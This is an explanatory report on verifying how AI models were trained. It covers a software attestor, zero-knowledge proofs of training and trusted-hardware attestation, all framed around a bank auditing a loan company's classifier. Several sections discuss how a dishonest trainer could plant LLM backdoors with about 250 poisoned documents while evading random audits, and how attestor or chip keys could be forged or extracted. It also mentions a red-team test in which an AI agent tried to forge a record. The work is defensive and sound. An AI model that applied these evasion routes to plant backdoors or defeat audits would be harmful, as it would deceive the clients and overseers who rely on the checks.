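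In another experiment, the team attacked the fingerprint directly by trying to alter a 100-million-parameter model's answers to selected texts while keeping its fingerprint the same. The fingerprint revealed every altered model they report, though other attacks might do better.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If a trainer alters the weights without affecting either the fingerprint or the running averages, a replay compares just one randomly chosen weight. For a false update that changes 1,000 of 100 million weights, the guaranteed chance of detection is

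$$0.01 \times \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-7}$$

or one in ten million. Training on undeclared data in the normal way would usually disturb the running averages too, and then the chance is the full 1%.

Liu and Sharma also say that a cheat would need 100 full training runs on average to get one false record past the checks. That is roughly right for a run with 460 false updates, but a run with one false update would pass 99% of the time.

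Witnesses makes no claim about the starting weights either. The verifier receives them, and Liu and Sharma assume that it would notice anything suspicious. A backdoor hidden in the random numbers is designed to escape such inspection. The bank could close this gap by combining Witnesses with a jointly chosen seed, which would let it recompute the starting weights itself.

### Can the trainer forge the attestor?

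All of this depends on the attestor producing an accurate record, and the attestor is software on a computer that the trainer controls. A trainer who extracted its signing keys could sign an invented record, choose which updates to check, and fix the result of every draw in their own favour.

Liu and Sharma describe two ways to prevent this. Their proofs assume an attestor whose own computation comes with a cryptographic proof. The practical version, which produced the overheads above, instead uses white-box cryptography. This technique is meant to scramble a program and its keys so thoroughly that someone who can read the program still cannot work out the keys or imitate the program. Liu and Sharma call it an "engineering assumption" that the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify the attestor.

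The evidence for this assumption is thin. The team gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and told it to reverse-engineer the program and produce a valid but false record. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. A company with a valuable model to protect could hire specialists for months, and one success might let the company forge any number of records.

The attestor also shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, so the trainer could try to alter the functions the attestor calls. Witnesses checks these functions for changes, but Liu and Sharma call this protection best-effort. They did not get a full professional security audit, and they do not claim that the scrambled program is completely secure. Their paper is a preprint, and they ran all of its tests themselves.

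The practical version may be good enough for its original purpose of making machine learning papers easier to trust, because few researchers would spend months breaking an attestor to improve their place on a leaderboard. A bank that fears sabotage should not rely on it alone.

### Finding 250 poisoned documents

A check for undeclared training data must be able to detect the smallest amount that can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish to the training data. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

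One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. A limit on the percentage of undeclared data is therefore a poor safeguard, because even a tiny percentage can include far more poison than an attacker needs.

Suppose that a trainer adds 250 such documents without declaring them, each in a different update, and that the verifier replays a random 1% of updates. If replay always exposes a false update, the chance of finding at least one is

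$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%$$

If the trainer packs all 250 into one update, the chance is 1%, but packing may weaken the poison. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and it needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained a higher share of them. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

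They did not test putting 250 documents in a single update, and that attack might well fail. But a dishonest trainer controls all of the data, so it has no reason to stop at 250. In another experiment with the same model, four batches of 1,024 examples each, all of them poisoned, were enough to create a strong backdoor.

| Undeclared poison | False updates | Chance that a 1% check finds one | Did the backdoor work? |
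|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, spread out | 250 | 92% | Yes, at 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
| 250 documents, packed together | 1 | 1% | Not tested |
| 4,096 examples in four batches | 4 | 4% | Yes, at 6.9 billion parameters |
| 100 examples at the end of fine-tuning | About 7 | 7% | Yes, at 8 billion parameters with a constant learning rate |

The verifier would have to replay 53% of all updates to have a 95% chance of catching the trainer in the third row. The last row is less worrying, because a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples takes only about 300 updates at the batch size used, and the verifier could replay them all.

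A packed backdoor may also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data after five fully poisoned batches, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. A trainer could avoid this by adding the poison near the end, but in fine-tuning this failed when the learning rate was almost zero by then. The evidence on packing comes from only a few backdoors and training schedules, so a client cannot count on packing to spoil an attack.

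### Harmful data that the trainer declares

A trainer can pass all these checks by declaring the poisoned documents. The seed then depends on them, the model overfits to them at the expected time, their hashes appear in the record, and every replay matches. The proof is valid because the trainer did use the data it declared.

The same goes for poison that an outsider plants on the web, which is the attack Souly and colleagues had in mind. Somebody has to examine the data to find it, and random sampling is slow. The largest model's training text would fill about 155 million documents as long as the average poisoned one, so a random sample of 10,000 would have a 1.6% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents. Software could search the whole dataset for gibberish, but other kinds of poison can look like ordinary text.

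An exclusion query helps only if the bank already knows what to look for. But if someone later identifies one of the poisoned documents, the bank can search the record for its hashes to find which updates used it, and therefore which checkpoints were saved before it was used.

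## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Witnesses relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine, where the trainer may be able to break into it. Replay avoids that risk, but the verifier sees the data and usually checks only a sample of steps. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the loan company prove every step without revealing its borrowers' records or giving the bank access to its computers, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the training.

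### What the trainer proves

The trainer proves that it knows a dataset $D$ and weights $W$ for which

$$\text{Com}(D) = c_D, \qquad \text{Com}(W) = c_W, \qquad W = A(D; s)$$

Com is the commitment scheme, $A$ is the training algorithm with all its settings, and $s$ is the randomness. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, require that the proof reveal nothing else about the data or the model. The bank sees the two commitments, the algorithm and the source of the randomness. The trainer must not control that source, because a trainer who did could backdoor the model and still produce a valid proof. The algorithm is often a trade secret, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs do not hide it, because the procedure for checking them has the algorithm built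 in.

A proof of the whole training run covers every step, including the few altered ones that a random audit could miss. If even one of 78,000 steps is computed incorrectly, the statement being proved is false, and the trainer has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

### Turning a gradient step into equations

Proof systems do arithmetic on whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. They handle addition and multiplication easily, but not fractions, comparisons or exponentials. The trainer therefore multiplies every number by a scale factor, say 1,000, and rounds it. A weight of 0.50 becomes 500, a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 10 and a gradient of 1.97 becomes 1,970. Multiplying the learning rate by the gradient gives 19,700, which includes the scale factor twice, so the trainer divides it by 1,000 and rounds to 20. The new weight is 500 −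 20 = 480, which stands for 0.480.

The proof system can't divide, but it can check an answer that the trainer supplies. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present a system called ZkAudit that does this for rounded division. The whole number $b$ is $a/c$ rounded to the nearest whole number if

$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \leq r < 2c$$

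Here, 2 × 19,700 + 1,000 = 2,000 × 20 + 400, so $b = 20$ and $r = 400$. Without the limit on $r$, a dishonest trainer could claim that $b = 5$ and $r = 30{,}400$. To prove that $r$ is within the limit, the trainer shows that it appears in a fixed table of permitted values. Cryptographers call this a lookup.

Earlier systems rounded down, which takes less computation to prove. But rounding down turns a small update, such as 0.9 units, into 0, so the model learns nothing from it. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried rounding down in three versions of an image classifier, accuracy fell by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

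The ReLU function needs a different trick, because it depends on whether a number is negative. In Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, the trainer supplies the absolute value $z'$ of each input $z$, and a number $q$ that is 1 if the input is positive and 0 if it is negative. The proof then checks three equations:

$$z = z'(2q-1), \qquad a = z'q, \qquad g_z = g_a q$$

The function's output is $a$, and $g_a$ and $g_z$ are the gradients with respect to its output and input. If $z = -3$, then $z' = 3$ and $q = 0$, so $a$ and $g_z$ are both zero. The proof must also show that $z'$ is not negative and that $q$ is 0 or 1.

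Exponentials come from lookup tables, but rounding can still make the output of softmax badly wrong. Softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. Suppose the exponentials are 0.5 and 1, stored with a scale factor of 1,000 as 500 and 1,000. The probabilities should be one third and two thirds, but dividing the stored values by their sum, 1,500, and rounding gives 0 and 1. ZkAudit multiplies the stored values by the scale factor again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667.

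Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets the bank check a sum without adding it up. Suppose that $f(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 3y$, and the trainer claims that its four values for $x$ and $y$ equal to 0 or 1 add up to 14:

1. The trainer adds up over $y$ and sends the result, $5 + 4x$. The bank checks that the values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ add up to 14.
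2. The bank picks a random $x$, say 10, for which the formula gives 45.
3. The trainer sends $f(10, y) = 21 + 3y$. The bank checks that the values at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ add up to 45.
4. The bank picks a random $y$, say 7, for which this formula gives 42. The trainer opens its commitment to $f$ at that point, and the bank checks that the value is 42.

A trainer who claimed a total of 15 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random $x$. The trainer must then defend that value in the next round. A sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds. Zero-knowledge versions of the protocol also hide the numbers.

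### Joining the steps

To link the steps, each proof includes commitments to the weights before and after its step, and the weights at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next. The bank could check each proof separately. In ZkAudit, a proof for an image classifier is 9 kilobytes and takes about 10 milliseconds to check. At one proof per step, a run of 78,000 steps would produce about 700 megabytes of proofs, which would take 13 minutes to check.

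Recursion greatly reduces this work. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can prove that it checked the proofs of two neighbouring steps and that their weights match. It then combines these new proofs in pairs, and after 17 rounds a single proof covers all 78,000 steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses this method and reports a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

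Sun and colleagues save work differently, by having the trainer commit to the inputs and outputs of every layer at every step. The proofs then don't have to follow the order of training, so the trainer can stack the same operation from many layers and steps and prove all the copies together. The proof for $N$ copies is longer than the proof for one by an amount that grows with $\log N$.

The guarantee from a proof of training depends on cryptographic assumptions and, in some systems, on how the public parameters were generated. In ZkAudit's main version, more than 75 parties generated these parameters together, and the setup is secure if at least one of them was honest. A longer training run also gives a forger more chances to produce a false proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that millions of training steps reduce the security level by about 25 bits, which would leave roughly 100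 of the original 128.

### What the systems can prove

Garg and others introduced a practical proof of training for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, in 2023. This proof could be enough for some loan classifiers. Later systems covered neural networks, then the fine-tuning of language models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 new weights instead of 16.8 million.

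| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, from Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| zkDL, from Sun and colleagues | Eight layers, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step of 64 images |
| ZkAudit, from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 48–328 seconds per image, depending on precision |
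| VeriLoRA (2026) | Language models with 3–13 billion parameters, LoRA only | 122–249 seconds per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model of unreported size, LoRA only | 17–31 seconds per step |

The Kaizen figure comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the VeriLoRA figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The rows are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, precision and what they prove. For example, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that Kaizen and zkDL left out softmax.

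A published time per step gives a rough idea of the cost of a full run. This is arithmetic, not a measurement. If each of the 78,000 steps in Jia and colleagues' image classifier took as long to prove as a Kaizen step, the proof would take

$$78{,}000 \times 15 \text{ minutes} = 19{,}500 \text{ hours}$$

or about 2.2 years. At zkDL's speed, it would take less than 22 hours. A LoRA run of 300 steps at VeriLoRA's slowest speed would take about 21 hours, not counting up to nine minutes for the commitments. Proving steps on several machines at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

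ZkAudit's costs for whole training runs are also estimates. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained the models in full but only calculated the cost of the proofs, which came to as little as $282 for a model within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training. A bank could reasonably pay that for a small classifier.

Proving is slow partly because it involves every intermediate value, not just the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. In VeriLoRA, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

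A trainer can avoid proving the training steps if the task has a suitable structure. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on how close the final weights are to the best ones. For some simple models, including logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, the loss has a single lowest point, and a small gradient over the whole dataset shows that the weights are near it. The random seed then hardly matters. A neural network's loss has many low points, so a small gradient is much weaker evidence of how the network was trained.

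### Verifiable fine-tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* comes closest to what a client of a language model company would want. The trainer commits to its data, the starting model and a list of rules, and then proves that LoRA training under those rules produced the final weights. The rules can include quotas, such as a limit on how many examples in each pass come from one source. The trainer can also hide which examples it used in a step while proving that they all belong to the committed dataset.

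Xia and colleagues report a working system, tested on English and bilingual instructions. The simplified arithmetic increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%. They say the tests used two to four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but they don't give the model's size. This makes the proving times hard to interpret, since a training step takes less time to prove for a smaller model. They describe training small parts of the original weights and learning from people's preferences only as extensions of the method.

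Fixed-point numbers and approximate functions introduce errors, so the verifier accepts any updated weight within a stated tolerance of the exact result. A dishonest trainer could in principle push a weight in the same direction at every step, moving it by up to 300 times the tolerance over 300 steps. This gives the trainer much less freedom than unchecked steps would, but the bank should ask how large the tolerance is. The proof starts from a public model, so it does not rule out a backdoor planted before fine-tuning.

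### A proposal for the largest models

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, set out a design for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Its most immediate use would be to check that a company stayed below a legal limit on training computation. The design works as follows:

1. Before training, the company publishes a digest that covers its training specification, its data and the starting weights.
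2. During training, it publishes hashes of six arrays of intermediate values per layer at every step.
3. A device under the auditor's control hashes the traffic between the company's machines.
4. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in an array. The company repeats the necessary calculations and proves in zero knowledge that those entries are correct and match the hashes.

The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform, whereas earlier systems prove a fixed-point version of the training. It also keeps the network's design secret.

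The design is practical because it proves only a very small part of the training run. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving every matrix multiplication in one step of Llama 3.1 405B would involve $5.5 \times 10^{18}$ constraints, the basic equations of the proof. They assume that 1,024 GPUs can process a billion constraints per second, so this would take about 174 years. Sampling reduces the time to about seven hours.

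The result is a random audit that keeps the data private but, like other random audits, can easily miss small changes. Checking 4,605 random entries will almost certainly reveal a change to 1% of an array, but would have only about a 0.014% chance of finding one changed entry in an array of 33 million. The suggested schedule for a run of 100,000 steps includes only ten checks of complete steps, along with thousands of narrower ones. That suits the original purpose, since seven random checks of the input data would have a 99% chance of exposing a company that trained on twice the declared amount. However, the schedule would probably not catch a saboteur who altered four steps.

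Most of the system does not exist yet:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters, on eight H100 GPUs: 1.6–8.2% slower |
| Hashing intermediate values | Estimated to slow training by 0.5–1.5% |
| Proving the chosen samples | Estimated at $326,000 for a $100 million run |
| Proving the backward pass, which computes the gradients, in floating-point arithmetic | Not yet demonstrated for a full language model |
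| Open, verified device to hash network traffic at 400 gigabits per second | Design target |

The auditor would have to install its devices on the links between machines, or trust network cards that sign the traffic passing through them. Neither method would capture traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Nobody has yet settled how to match the bytes on the network with the arrays in the company's record. The company would need about 81 terabytes to store the weights from the latest 100 steps. A run of this size might also contain 100 to 1,000 silent calculation errors caused by hardware faults. One of these errors could make an honest company fail a check, and a dishonest company could disguise its changes as faults.

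Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, but they list thirteen open problems and call the backward pass the riskiest. If that problem can't be solved, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The paper makes a serious case that the approach could work, but its evidence does not support the title's stronger claim that it "is possible". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is more cautious. It plans mainly to examine the evidence on isolated computers, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative fallback, to use if they mature.

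### Asking questions about hidden data

In ZkAudit's second stage, an auditor can query the committed data and weights without seeing them. The auditor chooses a function $F$. The trainer computes $F(D, W)$ and publishes the result with a proof that it used the same data and weights as in the proof of training. If $F$ counts the women in the loan records, the bank learns only the number. This is far more reliable than Duddu and colleagues' test of the weights, which often rejected honest trainers.

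Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits:

- **Copyright.** The trainer proves that none of its 1,020 flower photographs closely resembles a rights holder's picture. This costs $108.
- **Censorship.** The trainer proves roughly where a film ranks in a recommendation system. An answer to within 5 percentage points costs $0.42, and one to within 1 point costs $10.59.
- **Changed inputs.** The trainer proves how recommendations would differ if it had trained on different data or with different settings. This requires a second proof of training, and the total cost is $8,456.

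The answers themselves can reveal private data. If the bank asked for the total income of all borrowers and then for the total without Ms Jones, it could subtract the second from the first to find her income. Somebody has to approve the questions, and the trainer can refuse to answer. A copyright audit could also miss a disguised copy if $F$ measures resemblance poorly.

An auditor who cares only about the finished model can skip the proof of training. The protocol of Liang and colleagues instead provides a holdout test that keeps the weights hidden. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test cases, then proves the model's score on them. This order prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test. For language models with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a 512-token text took 131 seconds. Despite the phrase "proof of training"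 in the paper's title, the protocol does not show which data or algorithm produced the weights.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof of training starts from the committed file, so it cannot show who collected the records or whether the borrowers consented. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest adding proofs that the data came from a particular database and that the trainer prepared them correctly. Even with these proofs, the data could be false. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a program fetching data from a website can prove where it got a figure but not that the figure is true.

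The trainer may also choose a bad algorithm. It could declare a learning rate of zero and validly prove that 78,000 steps left the random starting weights unchanged. Less obvious choices, such as stopping too early or giving some borrowers extra weight, would produce equally valid proofs. The bank can read the algorithm, but it needs someone who can judge whether the choices in it are sound. If the trainer keeps the weights secret, the bank also cannot scan them for a crude backdoor.

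Finally, the bank has to know that the model it uses is the committed one. If it receives the weights, it can recompute the commitment and compare the two. This check fails if the trainer proved the training of a fixed-point model but delivered a floating-point or compressed version, unless the trainer also proves the conversion. If the model stays on the trainer's servers, the bank needs a separate proof for each answer. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. They also list a company's claim, from a blog post without peer review, of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model.

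## Training inside trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the machine that produced it, but for most neural networks, producing the proof takes far longer than the training. The loan company can avoid most of that extra time by training its classifier inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor seals off from all other software, including the operating system. The processor then signs a statement about the program it ran, using a key that belongs to the chip instead of the publisher's key used for an ordinary model signature. The attestor that Liu and Sharma designed does a similar job in software, but only scrambled code protects its keys from the trainer.

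### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets the bank check from a distance which program a processor is running. With Intel's SGX, which protects a single program in an area of memory called an enclave, it works as follows:

1. **Measure.** The processor hashes the training program as it loads into the enclave. The digest is called the measurement.
2. **Isolate.** The processor stops all other software from reading or changing the enclave's memory.
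3. **Run.** The program trains the model and hashes its inputs and outputs.
4. **Sign.** The processor puts the measurement and the program's digests into a document called a quote, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. **Verify.** The bank checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with that of the program it expected.

If the loan company altered the program to read a second file of shopping records, the measurement would change. The bank can also send a random number for the program to include in the quote, so that the company cannot reuse an old quote.

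Intel's newer TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so the trainer can use ordinary training software. However, the measurement covers much more code.

### Signing a statement about a training run

In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) used SGX to make written descriptions of datasets and models verifiable. They call these descriptions verifiable property cards. A script inside an enclave measures a property, and an attestation quote ties the result to that script.

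For a training run, the enclave takes the data $D$, the network design and the settings, trains the weights $W$, and produces

$$\text{Sign}\big(\text{proof of training},\ H(W),\ H(\text{design}),\ H(D),\ H(\text{settings})\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. The bank compares $H(W)$ with the digest of the model it received, and $H(D)$ with the digest that the lender signed. A dishonest company might try to have the enclave hash one file and train on another. Laminator prevents this by hashing each file while reading it into protected memory.

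Other enclaves produce statements about the mix of people in a dataset, a model's accuracy on a test set, or the model's answer to one input. Shared digests link these statements. For example, one statement could attest that half the borrowers in a file were women, a second that a classifier was trained on that file, and a third that the classifier scored 88 percent on a named test set. The enclave counts the women directly, so it avoids the errors that come from inferring the mix from the model's weights.

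The bank must still check which script made each claim. The company could write a script that always reports "half women", and the processor would sign its output like any other. Laminator's verifier therefore keeps a list of approved measurements and the kind of claim each may support.

Hashing and signing added very little to the training time:

| Model | Weights | Time in the enclave | Added by Laminator |
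|---|---|---|---|
| Income classifier, census data | 12,290 | 11 seconds | 0.035 seconds |
| Age classifier, face photographs | 9.2 million | 311 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Film review classifier | 2.0 million | 3,564 minutes | 0.12 seconds |

The first row shows the highest training overhead that Duddu and colleagues measured, 0.32%. But their baseline was already running inside the enclave, so these figures exclude the overhead of the enclave itself, which can be large. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training an image model on 2,048 examples took 6.8 seconds normally and 210.7 seconds in a trusted environment, about 31 times as long.

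If the classifier stays on the company's servers, the bank may want a signed statement for each decision. The small income classifier took less than a millisecond to load and answer, while hashing and producing a quote took 30 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues suggest creating a signing key inside the enclave, attesting to it once, and using it to sign every answer. This reduced the added time to 0.9 milliseconds.

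### Adding graphics processors

Recent NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100 and B200, have a protected mode that works with a sealed virtual machine on the main processor. The GPU signs its own statement about its firmware and configuration. The two processors then agree on secret keys and encrypt the traffic between them.

PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to extend property attestation to language models. The virtual machine adds the GPU's attestation report to its own evidence, so the bank would notice if the trainer had attached an unprotected GPU.

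Large datasets cause a further difficulty, because they stay on an ordinary disk and the program reads records from them in random order. The host could change a record between one reading and the next. The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the results:

$$\prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i \,\|\, i$ is a record joined to its position in the file, $h$ turns it into a large number, and $q$ is a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same in any order, so one short value can represent the whole dataset. Including the position prevents the host from supplying record 12 when the program requests record 7.

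This value does not reveal the order in which the program used the records, so the bank should make sure that the attested settings include the jointly chosen seed.

The hashing takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of how much other work the program does. This hardly matters in training, but computing the distribution of one attribute over a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. The trainer can reuse that result for every model it trains on the same data.

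### Many GPUs and many machines

GPUs that share a training job must keep combining their gradients. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a common method in which the GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a ring. With $n$ GPUs this takes $2(n-1)$ rounds, or six for four GPUs and 14 for eight. In every round, each GPU must encrypt what it sends, then decrypt and authenticate what it receives. Training software normally sends many small messages so the GPUs can calculate while they wait, but securing each message takes time. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown considerably.

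*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a much smaller slowdown on a machine with eight B200s. All of it came from encrypted traffic between the GPUs, and the calculations inside each GPU ran at nearly full speed. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

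| Source | Job | Compared with | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Training GPT-2 on an H100 | The same protected machine, without hashing and signing | 0.01% overhead with data in memory, 5.6% with data on disk |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning, models with 4–8 billion parameters | The same | 0.1–2.3% overhead |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training models with 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight B200s | An unprotected machine | 11–13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic |
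| Lee and colleagues | Training GPT-2-XL on four GPUs | Unprotected GPUs | 41.6 times as long, or 3.03 times after tuning |

Together, the figures from the two 2026 studies suggest that attested training on one machine with recent GPUs might take up to about 20% longer than ordinary training. Neither study measured the total overhead, and Asad and Grunseid left out the time for attestation and starting the virtual machine.

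The largest models need many machines, and the bank would need evidence from every one, because a single dishonest machine could add false gradients to the shared total. NVIDIA's protected mode also blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, so the data have to take a slower path through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this delay. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that each machine could attest to its own share of the data, and that the verifier could multiply the resulting values into one for the whole dataset. They leave the problem of corrupted machines to future work, and Spoczynski and colleagues do the same with the problem of coordinating several trusted environments.

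Jin and colleagues avoid these problems by training outside the trusted environment and using it only for checks. A provider fine-tunes its own secret model on a client's data and commits to intermediate values during training. The client later picks random blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. An enclave on the provider's premises replays those blocks and reports whether the results match the committed values, so the client never sees the weights.

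For Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, recording the values slowed training by 11–28% and took up 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. Like other random audits, the method can easily miss a provider who tampers with only a few blocks.

### Whom the bank has to trust

An attestation is only as good as four things that the bank cannot check from the quote:

| The bank trusts | What could go wrong |
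|---|---|
| The chip makers | A design flaw lets other software into the enclave, or a signing key leaks |
| The measured program | It contains a mistake or a hidden instruction that nobody noticed |
| The physical site | Somebody with access to the machine tampers with the hardware |
| The source of the data | The records were false before the enclave hashed them |

For the second row, somebody has to read the program. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a training method meant to protect people's privacy. An attestation can show that the trainer ran the method's code, but not that the code is correct. For the last row, they rely on outside certificates, such as a lender's signature on its file.

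*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the general problem as trust shifting from the model to the attestor. The prototype platform in *AIBoMGen* (2026) trains models in a fixed way and signs the records itself, so clients have to trust whoever runs it. Its design allows a trusted environment to be added later.

Leaks through side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory use, matter less here than in most uses of this hardware, because the loan company already has the training data. The danger is that it might learn the signing key by spying on its own training run.

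### When the trainer owns the machine

Cloud customers commonly use trusted environments to protect their data from the company that runs the computers. The bank has a harder problem if the loan company trains on its own machines, because the suspected party then has the hardware in its own building. It can open the case and attach equipment unobserved, with no time limit.

The trainer also needs to succeed only once. With the key from one genuine processor, it could sign quotes for training runs that never happened. The bank would see a valid certificate and the expected measurement, and could not tell from the quote that somebody had tampered with the chip.

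In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated trusted execution environments on deployed server processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to protect against such attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who tap or alter the connection between a processor and its memory, or who physically swap GPUs. They used a tool called Tamarin to verify that nobody could forge or replay their protocol's messages, but the proof assumes the hardware works as intended.

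The guarantees cover some physical access. According to Lee and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker who taps the links between chips, so the GPUs encrypt their traffic. It assumes that nobody can get inside the chip packages, which also hold the GPU's memory. The main processor is therefore more likely to be the weak point, because its memory usually sits on separate chips.

The bank can reduce the risk by requiring the loan company to train in someone else's data centre, where the company would control the software but have no physical access to the hardware. The bank would have to trust the data centre not to help the company cheat, and would need it to confirm that the processor named in the quote is on its premises. If the company uses its own machines, attestation still makes cheating difficult for a trainer who only wants to save money, but it gives much weaker assurance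 against a saboteur with a laboratory able to tamper with the hardware.

### What the bank gains over a cryptographic proof

In Laminator's tests, an enclave took 311 minutes to fully train a face classifier built on the VGG-11 network. The proof system Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per training step for the same network design, so it could have proved about 21 steps in that time. The data and hardware differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. Recent GPUs widen it because they can run attested training on models with billions of parameters.

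In return, the bank accepts the risk that somebody could extract a key from a processor and forge attestations without anyone knowing, whereas breaking a sound proof system would require a mathematical advance. Once such an attack becomes public, the bank may also doubt older attestations from the same kind of chip. Publishing each attestation in a time-stamped log when it is made would help, because a forger could not backdate entries.

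The bank may not need to make this trade for a very simple classifier. Duddu and colleagues report that the proof by Garg and others for logistic regression took 72 seconds per pass through about 262,000 records with 1,024 attributes each. They consider this a heavy computation, but a bank that buys one scoring formula a year could easily wait that long, and it would not have to trust a chip maker or a site.
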